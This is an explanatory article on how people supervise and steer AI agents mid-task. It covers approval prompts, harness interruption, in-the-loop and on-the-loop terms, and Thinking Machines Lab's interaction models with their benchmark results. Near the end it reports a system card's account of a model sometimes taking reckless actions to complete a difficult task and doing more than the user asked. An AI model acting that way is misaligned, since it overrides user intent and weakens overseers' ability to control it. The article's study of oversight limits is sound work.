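# Human feedback and intervention while an AI system carries out a task

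## How people supervise an AI system while it works

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or using websites, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. People use agents to write software, book travel and compile research. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) write in *Magentic-UI* that such tasks can take from a few minutes to a few hours. During that time, the user may notice a mistake, remember something relevant or change their mind. Developers and researchers disagree about how much the user should be able to intervene before the agent finishes, and how much to rely on them to do so.

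### The agent's cycle

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, the ordinary software that passes the model inputs, runs its actions and can pause or stop it. The model can act only by writing a request, for instance to read a particular file, which the harness then carries out, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the tools the model may use. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for one action. If it produces a tool call, the harness executes the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and gives the prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with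 no tool call, and then control returns to the user.

A small job needs only a few passes. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers who build on the company's coding agent Claude Code, has an example in which the agent repairs three failing tests in three passes and uses a fourth for its closing message. Larger jobs take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin allows for hundreds before the user gets control back. (The two companies count differently. Anthropic's guide calls each pass a "turn", while Bolin uses the word for the whole stretch from the user's message to the agent's closing message. Bolin's sense is the useful one for supervision, and "turn" has that sense below.)

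Suppose a user asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records in a database of 50,000 rows. The agent looks up the table's column names, counts the rows that share an email address or a phone number, and then starts merging. Wherever two rows have the same phone number, it copies the details into one row and deletes the other. When the agent is halfway through the table, the user remembers that members of one household can share a phone number, so some of the merged records belong to different people, such as a mother and her son. The agent has broken no rule, because the user never told it about shared numbers.

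### Where a person can step in

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, identifies four points at which a person can review or intervene: before handing over the task, during planning, during execution and at the output stage.

Before the work starts, the user can restrict what the agent may touch and can ask to see a plan. In one Claude Code mode, described in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent explores the files and proposes a plan but does not edit the source files. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, displays the plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can rewrite any step, and the agent does nothing until the user accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues argue that a misunderstanding is far easier to clear up at this stage than after a run of several hours. However, the user has to recognise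 a bad step before seeing any results. For example, a user might accept the step "merge rows with the same phone number" without realising that people in the same household may share a number, and that the step would then combine their records.

While an agent works, the harness can hold an action until the user answers an approval prompt. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a personal agent, the harness stops at the tool call, stores the tool's name, the proposed inputs and the reason for the call, and sends these to the user. The run stays intact however long the answer takes. The agent can also pause this way to ask a question, and the model receives the user's reply as if it were a tool's output. To judge an approval request, the user has to understand the effect of that one action, which for a database command may mean reading a program. If the user refuses, Claude Code's harness sends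 the model a rejection message, and according to Anthropic the model typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. Refusing a merge without giving a reason would therefore stop that merge but not tell the agent anything about households.

Users don't want to approve every action, so developers have to choose which ones need approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and generally none for reading or searching. For actions in between, it recommends more scrutiny when an action affects other people, costs a lot or is new in the context, and it recommends that the agent ask the user when it has low confidence in its reading of the request. Some harnesses let the agent run until an action matches a risk signal of this kind, then halt it. *Externalization in LLM Agents*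 (2026) calls this an escalation trigger.

The user can also stop or steer the agent without being prompted. Steering means changing the agent's goal, constraints or method while it is working, without starting again. (Passi and Singh instead use the word for instructions and limits that the user sets before the run.) The agent keeps acting while the user reads, thinks and types, and the user has to work out what it has done and what it will do next, without a prompt to show which action matters.

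Intervening can be quite easy. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) ranks interventions by how much planning they require, assuming that planning is what makes them tiring. Pausing a system ranks lowest because, apart from monitoring, it requires a single decision about when to resume. Controlling the system in detail and changing its output rank slightly higher. But the ranking covers only what happens after a person decides to intervene, so it leaves out the work of noticing a reason to do so.

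After the work, the user can check the result, trace the steps that led to it and try to undo what went wrong. Some harnesses hold the results back for inspection before committing them. To check the work, the user has to know what a correct result looks like, and sometimes what a correct method looks like. How much they can undo depends on what the agent changed. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, which the user can restore, but Anthropic notes that these checkpoints do not cover databases or other remote systems.

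*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes what software checks can achieve at three points in a task, and the same limits apply to checks by a person. Checking the whole plan can prevent irreversible effects, but only if a complete plan exists. Checking before each action works even when the agent plans as it goes, but cannot cover actions that the model has not yet produced. Checking the finished run is useful for auditing and learning, but comes too late to prevent harm.

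### Why taking turns makes steering awkward

Most agents have a turn-based interface, in which the person and the model alternate. The person can often watch the agent's actions during its turn, but the model usually receives nothing new from the person until that turn ends. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) attributes this to the model itself, which receives no new information while generating output until it finishes or someone interrupts it. The company's remedy is an "interaction model", trained to perceive and respond at the same time. In the plain turn-based loop that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, the agent works until the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, so that judgment determines when the user can next contribute.

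Harnesses can let people intervene between the model's passes. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the user can press Escape to cancel the running tool call, and the agent then waits for a new instruction. The user can also type a correction without stopping the agent. Claude Code queues the message, and the model reads it when the running tool calls finish, before its next step.

So a correction arrives as promptly as the current tool call ends, and the length of a tool call is something that the user rarely chose and often cannot see. Reading a file takes an instant. A program that merges 50,000 rows may take an hour, and it is also one tool call. The difference decides what the user in the customer-records example can still save after remembering about households:

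| What the user does | If the agent merges 1,000 rows per action | If the agent runs one program over the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the plan beforehand | Saves nothing, because the user had not yet remembered | Saves nothing, for the same reason |
| Approves each action | Refuses the next batch and keeps 25,000 rows untouched | Saves nothing, having already approved the only action |
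| Types a correction | The current batch finishes, and about 24,000 rows follow the new rule | Saves nothing, because the model reads the message after the last row |
| Stops the agent | Keeps 24,000 to 25,000 rows untouched | Keeps the rows that the program has not reached, or all 50,000 if it saves its changes only at the end |
| Reviews the result and undoes it | Recovers everything if there is a backup or a full record of the merges | The same |

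When an agent is merging customer records and has wrongly combined a mother and her son, a correction that only states the new rule leaves them as one customer. The user must also ask the agent to review its earlier merges, and the agent can separate the two people only if their original rows still exist somewhere. A backup made before the run lengthens the intervention window, the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when nobody can undo the harm. But a backup can't undo an invoice that the company has sent to the wrong person in the meantime.

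### In the loop, on the loop and unattended

Three terms describe how involved a person is while an AI system works. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's input or approval before it continues. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can step in. In fully unattended operation, nobody watches, so any limits must be set before the system starts.

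The debate over weapons uses the same scheme. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire under an operator who can override them, and those that need no human input. For AI in general, IEEE's *Human In The Loop* describes the person on the loop as a monitor who intervenes only on exception. Usage varies, however. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, the Commission's 2019 guidelines use "in the loop" to mean that a human can intervene in every decision cycle, and count involvement in a system's design cycle as part of being "on the loop".

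A more serious ambiguity in "human in the loop" is which loop the phrase refers to. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch, but the missile then guides itself to the target with no human in the loop. Similarly, a user who approves one program to merge the whole customer table is in the loop for that command, but not for each of the thousands of judgements that two rows describe the same person.

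A person can also be on the loop in name only. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if that person's supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of human control. In the same sense, an office agent is unattended if its stop button is on a screen that nobody is looking at.

These arrangements are harness settings, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* notes that an operator can adjust them for each task, tool and organisation. One Claude Code user can have the agent ask before file edits and shell commands, while another can let an automated classifier review most actions and block risky ones without asking anyone. For unattended runs, Anthropic offers caps on the number of passes and on spending, and advises developers to bypass permission prompts only in isolated environments. Neither cap would have caught the household problem,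 because a wrong merge doesn't use more passes or money than a correct one.

### Collaboration and oversight

People give input to a working agent to improve the result, which is collaboration, and to prevent harm, which is oversight. People debating the subject often confuse the two, partly because a single remark can serve both purposes. The remark about households, for example, improves the customer list and also prevents the loss of real people's records.

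A way of supervising an agent can help the user improve its work without preventing harm, or the reverse. Suppose an agent is merging duplicate records in a company's contact list, and the user talks with it throughout, refining the matching rule as odd cases come up. The list keeps improving, but the agent also sends the phone numbers to an outside service to check their format, and the user learns of this a minute later, when the data has already left the company. If the harness instead blocks every outside connection and requires a yes or no before any deletion, no data leaks, but the user has no way to explain that families share phone numbers.

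The two purposes also call for different standards of success. A collaborator improves the result even by catching only half of the agent's mistakes, but whether a supervisor can tolerably miss half of the irreversible ones depends on how bad the worst missed mistake is.

Mozannar and colleagues argue that having people work alongside agents can make imperfect systems productive while preserving oversight and control. Thinking Machines Lab mainly emphasizes collaboration, arguing that in most real work users cannot fully specify what they want and then leave the system to work alone. Passi and Singh focus on oversight, arguing that a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

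Three positions have grown out of these concerns:

- Build for continuous collaboration: people should be able to give feedback throughout the work, and a model's capacity to take it in should grow along with its intelligence.
- Let agents work alone: a capable agent does best with a clear assignment and a long uninterrupted run, and constant requests for approval wear down the attention of the people who answer them (approval fatigue).
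- Do not count on a human supervisor as the safeguard: people should keep the power to intervene, but protection has to come from the design of the system and from the organisations that build and deploy it.

Studies of how people supervise an AI system while it works differ on four questions: whether feedback during a task improves the result, whether systems act on corrections and stop when told to, whether people can keep up with what an agent is doing, and what protects against harm when they can't.

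## The case for interactivity that grows with capability

Thinking Machines Lab makes the most detailed case for building AI systems around continuous collaboration. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the company in February 2025. It raised two billion dollars that July, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. In May 2026 it previewed its first interaction model, TML-Interaction-Small. In an interview the same week, WIRED's *Mira Murati Wants Her AI to ‘Keep Humans in the Loop’*, Murati accepted that superintelligent machines will come, but said the best way to good futures "is to keep humans in the loop".

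Murati uses the phrase "in the loop" loosely. An interaction model keeps working while it takes in what the user says, without waiting for them, so the user is on the loop, with a quicker way to step in.

### From incomplete instructions to a new kind of model

Thinking Machines Lab's argument of May 2026 has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In most real work, users cannot fully specify what they want in advance, so a good result depends on their clarifying and giving feedback along the way.
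2. Today's interfaces have no room for that feedback, and so they push people out of work that still needs them.
3. Developers usually add interactivity through a harness, and general improvements in models will overtake hand-built components of this kind.
4. Therefore interactivity has to be part of the model itself, where scaling the model makes it both smarter and a better collaborator.

The first premise fits the customer-records example, where the user had no reason to mention shared phone numbers until the merging was under way.

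For the second premise, Thinking Machines Lab draws on Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who wrote in 1991 that communication goes better when both people can interact with the same things, receive each other's words as they come, and speak and listen at the same time. A chat window offers little of this, and the lab compares using one to resolving a crucial disagreement by email. The lab also blames developers' priorities. AI companies often treat autonomous work as a model's most important capability, and one model card that the lab quotes reports less benefit from hands-on use.

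The third premise comes from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which holds that methods built on human insight into a problem eventually lose to general methods that use more computation. Thinking Machines Lab applies this to a hand-built component of voice assistants, the voice-activity detector, which is a small program that detects whether the user is speaking. The assistant starts its reply when the detector finds that the user has stopped. But a user who pauses may have finished or may be looking for a word, and a program that only detects speech can't tell the difference. The assistant also can't follow some requests, such as to interrupt the user at the first mistake, because the model does nothing until the detector reports silence.

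The first two premises are reasons to give people a better channel to an agent while it works, and a well-made harness might provide one. Only the third is a reason to build that channel into the model, and it is a generalisation from the history of AI rather than a finding about interactivity. The conclusion also combines a recommendation with a prediction. A reader could agree that interactivity *should* keep pace with intelligence but doubt that it *will* improve just because a model gets larger.

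### Knowledge that only the user has

Thinking Machines Lab's July 2026 essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human* gives a reason to think that people will still have something to add as models improve, even though the models might need less and less from them. It relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge is local, short-lived and spread across the people who use it. It also relies on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote about tacit knowledge, which people can apply but cannot fully put into words.

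The essay's examples are a chef working out a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging goods and prices. What they know changes as they see results and differs from one kitchen or shop to the next, so nobody can write it into a database once and for all. On this account, central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is spread among people like these, and more intelligent planners would still have failed. The lab argues that a centralised AI faces the same problem.

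Thinking Machines Lab concedes that intelligence alone is enough in some fields. The strongest chess engines train purely by playing against themselves, and AI models are solving long-standing problems in mathematics without human help. The lab says that in these fields the goal can be stated completely and doesn't change, and no knowledge is hidden, because the rules are universal and the whole board is visible.

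Those two features give a rough way to sort other work. A programming task with thorough automated tests is fairly close to chess, since the tests define the goal and the agent can read all the code. In the customer-records task, the goal is easy to state, but only the user knows the fact about shared phone numbers. For jobs in between, the value of interaction during the task depends largely on how much of the hidden knowledge the user could have given the agent at the start.

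Hayek's argument, if right, means that the knowledge has to come from the people who do the work, but not that they have to supply it live. A company could write down its matching rules or train a model on its own records. Thinking Machines Lab sells a service for customising models, and much of the essay argues for that rather than for conversation. Polanyi's idea supports live feedback better. If a user can recognise a bad merge on sight but could not have described it beforehand, a longer briefing won't help, and the user has to see some of the work while there is still time to change it.

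The essay also gives a political reason for keeping people involved. Governments and companies depend on what individuals produce, and Thinking Machines Lab argues that they would lose their incentive to care about people if they needed nothing from them. This would favour collaboration even where an agent did equally well alone. But the lab also says that a machine should do alone whatever it can do reliably, and should know when to invite feedback.

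### How an interaction model listens while it works

Language models process data as tokens, small units such as fragments of words or slices of sound. In a turn-based interface, the tokens form long alternating blocks, one for the user's whole message and one for the model's whole reply. Thinking Machines Lab cuts these blocks into "micro-turns" of 200 milliseconds. The model alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of incoming sound, video or text and generating 200 milliseconds of output, all in a single sequence.

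That sequence also includes silent slices. The model can tell from their number how much time has passed, which a turn-based model can't do from the words alone. When the user interrupts, their speech appears between slices of the model's own speech. The model determines at every step whether to speak or stay silent, so there is no separate turn detector.

Engineers call this kind of exchange full-duplex, meaning that both sides can send and receive at once, as on a telephone line. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, points out that the model does not literally do both at once. Like any language model, it is either reading tokens or producing them, and it switches so often that the user seldom notices. (In the lab's demonstration he did notice an awkward lag of about half a second at times.)

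The method only works if the model is very fast, and Thinking Machines Lab sped it up in several ways. Many systems that handle sound and images first pass them through large, separately trained networks called encoders. The lab only lightly processes sound and images before feeding them to the main network, and it trained all the parts together from scratch. It also rewrote some of the software that runs the model. Standard software is designed for occasional long prompts and does some setup for each one. Here a small piece of input arrives five times a second, so the lab's software keeps the sequence in the processor's memory and adds each piece to the end.

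Even so, 200 milliseconds is too short for planning a project or searching the web. When a request needs longer work, the interaction model passes it to a second, "background" model, which can reason at length and use tools. Thinking Machines Lab says the two models share their context, and the background model receives the full conversation rather than an isolated question. Meanwhile, the interaction model keeps talking with the user and, as results come in, adds them to the conversation at a suitable moment.

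### A spoken correction in the customer-records example

Suppose that the user has asked such a system to merge the duplicate customer records, and the background model is halfway through the table. The user says, "Hang on, people in the same household can share a phone number." The sentence takes about four seconds to say. With the lab's design, the correction would travel roughly like this:

1. The words "hang on" reach the interaction model within the first few slices. If it is speaking at the time, it can stop.
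2. After about 20 slices it has the whole sentence. It can answer almost at once, perhaps by asking whether it should also compare first names.
3. The correction becomes part of the context that the interaction model shares with the background model.
4. The background model takes the correction into account and changes its matching rule.

Thinking Machines Lab has built for and measured the first two steps. The last two are harder to assess. The lab explains how results return from the background model, but not how a new instruction affects that model when it is already in the middle of an action, and it writes that it has "just scratched the surface" of how the two models can work together. Goedecke expects that any regular language model could serve as the background model. If so, it would behave like the agents described earlier and read the correction only when its current tool call ended.

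In that case the size of each action matters as much as it did for a typed correction. If the background model is running one program over the whole table and the program has half an hour left, 9,000 more slices of conversation pass before it ends. The interaction model could discuss the mistake with the user during that time, but the program would keep repeating the mistake until it ended.

The faster conversation still helps. The user can mention the problem without stopping to type, ask what the agent is doing without interrupting it, and find out within a second or so whether the interaction model has understood. Faster conversation helps most when the work consists of many short steps, or when the user and the model are making something together on a screen.

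### The lab's test results

Thinking Machines Lab compared TML-Interaction-Small with voice models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Some of the rivals have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and the comparison includes OpenAI's model at "minimal" and "xhigh" (very high). Higher scores are better except in the first row.

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0 (minimal) | GPT-realtime-2.0 (xhigh) | Gemini-3.1-flash-live (minimal) |
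|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD-bench v1: delay before the model takes its turn | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 1.63 s | 0.57 s |
| FD-bench v1.5: handling of interruptions and other speech | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Audio MultiChallenge: intelligence and following instructions | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 26.8 |
| BigBench Audio: reasoning about spoken questions | 75.7 alone, 96.5 with the background model | 71.8 | 96.6 (at the "high" setting) | 71.3 |
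| QIVD: answering questions about live video | 54.0 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 54.7 |

FD-bench v1.5 gives the model prerecorded audio, and the model has to respond at certain times. The recordings cover four situations: the user interrupts, the user makes a listening noise such as "mm-hm", the user talks to somebody else, or other people speak in the background. The lab's model scored highest with 77.8, about two-thirds more than OpenAI's 46.8 and 43% more than Google's 54.3. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* overstated this lead when it described 77.8 as nearly double the scores of the main competitors.

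TML-Interaction-Small had mixed results on intelligence. On Audio MultiChallenge, it beat the quick version of OpenAI's model but lost to the version that reasons at length, which also takes four times as long to start talking. The lab claims that no other model was both as responsive and as capable. TML-Interaction-Small did worse on video, scoring below all but one of the models in the lab's comparison on QIVD. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Omni scored highest, at 59.0.

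Thinking Machines Lab wrote two tests of its own because existing ones don't cover everything its model can do. TimeSpeak measures whether a model can start speaking at times the user has set, for instance to give a reminder to breathe every four seconds. CueSpeak measures whether it speaks up at the right moment with the right content, for instance by supplying a word whenever the user slips into another language. Another language model grades both tests, and an answer counts only if its meaning and timing are both right. The lab also adapted three video benchmarks, including one that requires the model to count exercise repetitions aloud. It reports that no existing model can meaningfully perform any of these tasks, and that rival models stay silent or give wrong answers.

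That is partly because of how the lab wrote the tests. A model can only get full marks on CueSpeak by speaking at the same time as the user, which a turn-based system cannot do. CueSpeak is therefore good evidence that the lab's model has an ability the others lack, but it doesn't measure how useful that ability is.

All the scores for TML-Interaction-Small come from its developer. The rivals' scores come from Scale AI for Audio MultiChallenge and from Artificial Analysis for BigBench Audio. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* and *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* repeat the lab's figures. The AI Track's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Previews Real-Time AI Interaction Models* noted that the model was not yet publicly available, so outsiders could hardly have checked the figures at the time. As of December 2026, nobody outside the company appears to have repeated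 these tests on the model.

None of the tests involves correcting a long task. The speaker in FD-bench v1.5 is a recording, so they cannot change their mind in response to the model, and the test includes no ongoing task that an interruption could save. Thinking Machines Lab's safety work for the preview also concerned conversation. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests in natural speech and to keep refusing over a long exchange. Very long sessions remain difficult because continuous sound and video quickly fill the model's context. The lab says its design handles short and medium interactions well, but the tasks people give to agents can take hours.

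### How much of this is new

Goedecke argues that one part of the lab's achievement, full-duplex speech, is not new, since models such as Moshi, PersonaPlex and Nemotron VoiceChat already worked in tiny alternating slices and could handle interruptions. The lab itself cites these models. He finds it "at least a little shady" that the lab's demonstration so heavily emphasized live translation, which full-duplex speech models in general can do.

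He also doubts some of the scores. He argues that a model that has to respond within 200 milliseconds can't be especially intelligent, and his less charitable reading is that the background model was an easy way to post competitive numbers. The background model raises the BigBench Audio score from about 76% to about 96%. Thinking Machines Lab does mark which results used it, and the objection doesn't apply to the score of 77.8 for handling interruptions, which is not marked. It does apply to the broader claim that a single model becomes both smarter and more interactive, because on hard questions most of the extra intelligence came from a second model that takes no part in the conversation.

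In his more charitable reading, any model fast enough for live conversation needs a way to pass hard problems to a slower one. But he expects the handover to cause trouble, because the fast model has to identify which tasks to delegate and may have to retract an answer it has just given when the better one arrives. This could be a nuisance for someone supervising an agent, since the fast model might confidently agree to a correction that the slow one then fails to carry out.

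Goedecke credits the lab for scale and video. He estimates that its model has about twice as many active parameters as Moshi and 40 times as many in total. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and in this design only a small share of them are active at any one time.) He considers running a full-duplex model of that size fast enough to be the biggest real technical achievement, and he thinks that something like the overall approach has to be right.

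### Does a larger model interact better?

Thinking Machines Lab's central claim is a prediction that interactivity built into a model will improve as the model grows. A test would train the same kind of model at several sizes and compare how well each handles interruptions and corrections. The lab reports results for one size, 276 billion parameters with 12 billion active, and says its larger models are still too slow to serve interactively.

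That slowness is a problem for the claim. A larger model usually needs more computation for each token, while the time allowed for a slice stays at 200 milliseconds. Faster chips and better software can help, and the lab has already made progress on the software. But until these make the largest models fast enough, those models can't take part in the conversation directly and have to work in the background. The lab reports least about how corrections reach models working there.

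Research by another team suggests that a system can become much less capable without becoming noticeably worse at taking turns. *DuplexOmni* (2026) describes a system similarly divided into an interaction layer and a thinking layer. When the researchers replaced the thinking layer with a weaker model, the score for interaction quality barely changed, from 72.6% to 72.1%, while the score on BigBench Audio fell from 77.2% to 50.3%. With no thinking layer at all, the interaction score fell to 65.2%. The researchers conclude that the interaction layer mainly determines how well the system converses. A good interaction score is therefore weak evidence that a system understood what the user wanted. These results are compatible with Thinking Machines Lab's prediction, which is about enlarging the part of the system that does the talking.

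Small models can also be interactive. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (2026) presents a live-video model with about 8 billion parameters. Its developers kept it small so that it would respond quickly and other people could run it cheaply. They say they independently reached the same view as Thinking Machines Lab, that interactivity should come from the model rather than from an external harness of turn detectors, and they take this as a sign that the idea's "time has come". The agreement is some evidence that the design is practical, but not that it works better in larger models.

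In May, Thinking Machines Lab planned to release larger interaction models before the end of 2026. None seems to have appeared by December. The company has released other models in the meantime:

- Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), from July, introduced a model with 975 billion parameters and still described the interaction models as something that the company had previewed.
- Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) followed two weeks later with a model that has the same parameter counts as TML-Interaction-Small but works in turns.
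- Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), from November, announced a model with 594 billion parameters, which according to The Tribune does not support audio.
- Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) described a much smaller model later that month, which accepts only text and images.

In November, the "Interaction" entry in the company's list of models still linked to the post from May. Thinking Machines Lab says that Inkling 2 Small improved "particularly in long-horizon autonomous work", after training on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The company had accused others of putting this capability first. Improving it doesn't contradict that criticism, since the lab has also said that human judgement should shape models that compete with the best. But the company's published progress since May has been mostly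 in autonomy, and the claim about scaling has no more published support than it did then.

Thinking Machines Lab itself treats the steering of long tasks as an open problem. Eight days after news coverage of its interaction model preview, the lab offered $100,000 grants for research on interactivity (*Announcing Interactivity Research Grants*, 2026). One suggested topic was how people can get live updates from an agent during a long task and steer it as it works. The lab said current agents don't incorporate human feedback during such tasks. Another suggested topic was independent and fair evaluation of real-time interaction.

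Some evaluation of that kind has begun. *DuplexAct* (2026) defines eight actions that a full-duplex speech model should be able to perform, including taking a turn, holding the floor, interrupting and stopping, which here means to stop talking. It also separates each action from the conditions that call for it, so a model has to recognise *when* to stop as well as be able to. Although the actions are limited to speech, this is closer to what a supervisor needs.

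### Steering through the harness

The alternative is to leave the model turn-based and improve the software around it. The choice is less stark than the lab's argument suggests. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) sorts such systems into four levels by where the decision to speak or listen is made, and many designs fall between a separate detector and a fully interactive model.

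The evidence is divided on which approach works better for spoken conversation. *HiThink Turn* (2026) presents a separate module that controls turn-taking, the sort of component that Thinking Machines Lab expects general methods to overtake. The paper reports that the module had the highest overall score among the systems compared on Full-Duplex-Bench, 0.933 out of 1, with an average delay of 0.625 seconds. In one experiment, the module acted as soon as it recognised an interruption, instead of waiting until it was clear that the user wanted a reply. This raised the share of interruptions it handled successfully from 89% to 98% and cut the average time to a decision from 3.4 seconds to 1.3. The experiment changed only the rule for acting on the model's predictions, so a harness can have a lot of room for improvement even when the model stays the same.

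*Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. It compares Gander, an interactive model with 9 billion parameters, with a pipeline of separate components and with Google's Gemini Live 3.1. The pipeline always answered when it should, but it interrupted the user in 33% of cases. Gemini Live interrupted in 19.2% of cases but answered in only 78% of the scenarios. Gander did better on the two measures together, which its developers attribute to using the same model to write the reply and to predict whether to speak yet. In both studies, the developers ran the comparison themselves and their own system did best.

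OpenAI has gone furthest in using the harness to make agents interactive during long tasks. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published three months before the interaction models, told users that they could turn on a setting in the app to steer the coding agent while it worked, without losing context. The agent would give frequent updates, and users could ask questions and discuss approaches before it finished. OpenAI's reasoning partly resembles that of Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI argues that as models become more capable, the difficulty shifts from what agents can do to how easily people can direct and supervise many of them at once. But on this view, a more capable model makes interaction more necessary, and developers still have to build it. OpenAI also partly credits the new model for the better interaction, so its approach doesn't depend on harness design alone.

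The same announcement offers a little evidence that users don't always want more interaction. An OpenAI researcher had the agent analyse logs from early testing and estimate how often users reacted positively and how often the agent had to ask for clarification. OpenAI reports that people were happier because the agent understood their intentions better and made more progress per turn, with fewer clarifying questions. The analysis used simple text-matching rules on the company's own data, and it compared different models rather than different amounts of interaction with the same model, so it supports only tentative conclusions. Still, users may prefer an agent that needs less correction to one that is easier to correct.

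How quickly a correction takes effect in Codex is less clear than the announcement suggests. Vaughan (2026), in *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI*, explains that in the command-line version, pressing Enter sends a message straight into the current turn, and the agent adjusts without abandoning the work it has done. But an app user reports in *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the message seemed to wait until the current turn was over. The user found this handy for queuing the stages of a job, but it would be of little help to someone trying to stop a mistake before it happens.

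OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, a guide for developers who build products on its models, is more exact. Suppose a developer has built the record-merging agent on GPT-6 Astra, and the user types the correction about households. OpenAI's server confirms that it has accepted the message, which means only that the message is in a queue. The server waits until the model finishes the item it is writing and any tool already running on OpenAI's side finishes, then starts a new response that includes the correction. If the agent is waiting for a tool on the developer's side, such as the merge program, the correction waits too. If the connection drops in the meantime, the correction may be lost, so OpenAI advises developers to keep their own record of what users sent.

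According to the guide, only the GPT-6 models support this feature, although Codex users could steer an older model through the app months earlier. OpenAI doesn't explain the restriction, which may only reflect how it built the new interface. But if the restriction reflects how OpenAI trained the models, then steering through a harness also depends on the model having learned to handle new instructions partway through a task, and the two approaches have more in common than the dispute implies.

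Competition may blur the difference further. Semafor's *Thinking Machines previews ‘interaction models’* said in May that the leading companies could follow with similar products. In November, Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) announced live conversations with its assistant, which users can interrupt and which works on a request while they talk. Meta's examples are planning a trip and rehearsing for a job interview, where a late correction would at worst lead to a poor suggestion.

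Delay does more harm in the customer records example. OpenAI states that steering does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. Thinking Machines Lab's system would have the same problem if its background model had started the merge program. A faster channel would get word to the model sooner that some of these customers are different people, but the program would keep deleting rows until the harness canceled it.

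## The case for letting agents work without interruption

People who favour autonomy argue that delegating a job is valuable because it frees the user to do something else, so a user who has to sit with the agent has saved little time. They add that an agent loses most of its speed if it has to wait for a person, and that people who answer prompts all day stop reading them.

In the customer-records example, suppose the merge takes an hour of computing and the agent asks for approval before each of its 50 batches. If the user answers every prompt within five seconds, the approvals add only about four minutes, but the user has to stay at the screen the whole time. If the user does other work and checks the screen every ten minutes, the agent merges one batch after each check and then waits, so the job takes more than eight hours. Without the prompts, the job takes an hour and the user can do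 other work during it, but may find out about the mother and her son only at the end.

In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Martin argued that the right interface depends on how much a model can do alone. Around 2024, he recalled, a leading model could handle tasks that would take a person 10 to 20 minutes, so it made sense for the person to stay close and steer after each small piece of work. Later coding agents took on about an hour's work, but still ran on the developer's own computer, where it was easy to step in. The first agents that worked unattended were less satisfying, because they would hit an error and soon come back to the user. As models improve, he argued, a chat interface may hide what they can accomplish when left to work. Thinking Machines Lab also believes that interfaces lag behind models, but it wants to involve the person more closely.

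### The model card on hands-on use

Thinking Machines Lab quotes a model card without naming it. The quotation is from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document Anthropic published in April 2026 to report the model's abilities, tests and risks. The passage comes from a section on software engineering, which draws on the model's use inside Anthropic and some outside evaluation.

Anthropic mainly observed that people could give the model an engineering objective and leave it to investigate, write the code, test it and report back. Early testers said they could "set and forget" tasks of many hours for the first time. One description of the new way of working was "describe the task spec and how to verify progress, and come back later." The benefits were less clear when people worked with the model interactively, in a "hands-on-keyboard" pattern, and some users found it too slow.

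This is weak evidence that interaction itself is a poor way to work. In the passage, Anthropic gives no figures and describes no comparison of people doing the same tasks both ways. The only complaint it names is slowness, which a faster model might fix, and Thinking Machines Lab designed its interaction model for speed. The lab replies that in most real work, users can't specify everything in advance and walk away.

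Anthropic also reports that users returning to the model's work could find mistakes that were subtler than those of earlier models and took longer to verify. The model occasionally did more than the user had asked, or changed how existing software behaved in a way that wasn't obvious. Its notes were often terse and left out context that the reader might not have. Several engineers said that the bottleneck had moved from the model to their own ability to check its work and steer agents. So delegation saved them attention during the run, but they needed some of it afterwards to check the work.

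In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic wrote that the model could not be left alone to fix problems in live services, because it frequently mistook correlation for causation. The company also wrote that it had come to interact with the model less frequently than with its predecessors, because it was more reliable. But in the rare cases when the model failed, it sometimes took actions that Anthropic found "quite concerning", generally reckless measures to complete a difficult task. A user who has stopped supervising the model after many good runs will not be watching when it takes such an action.

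### How long a task can an agent complete alone?

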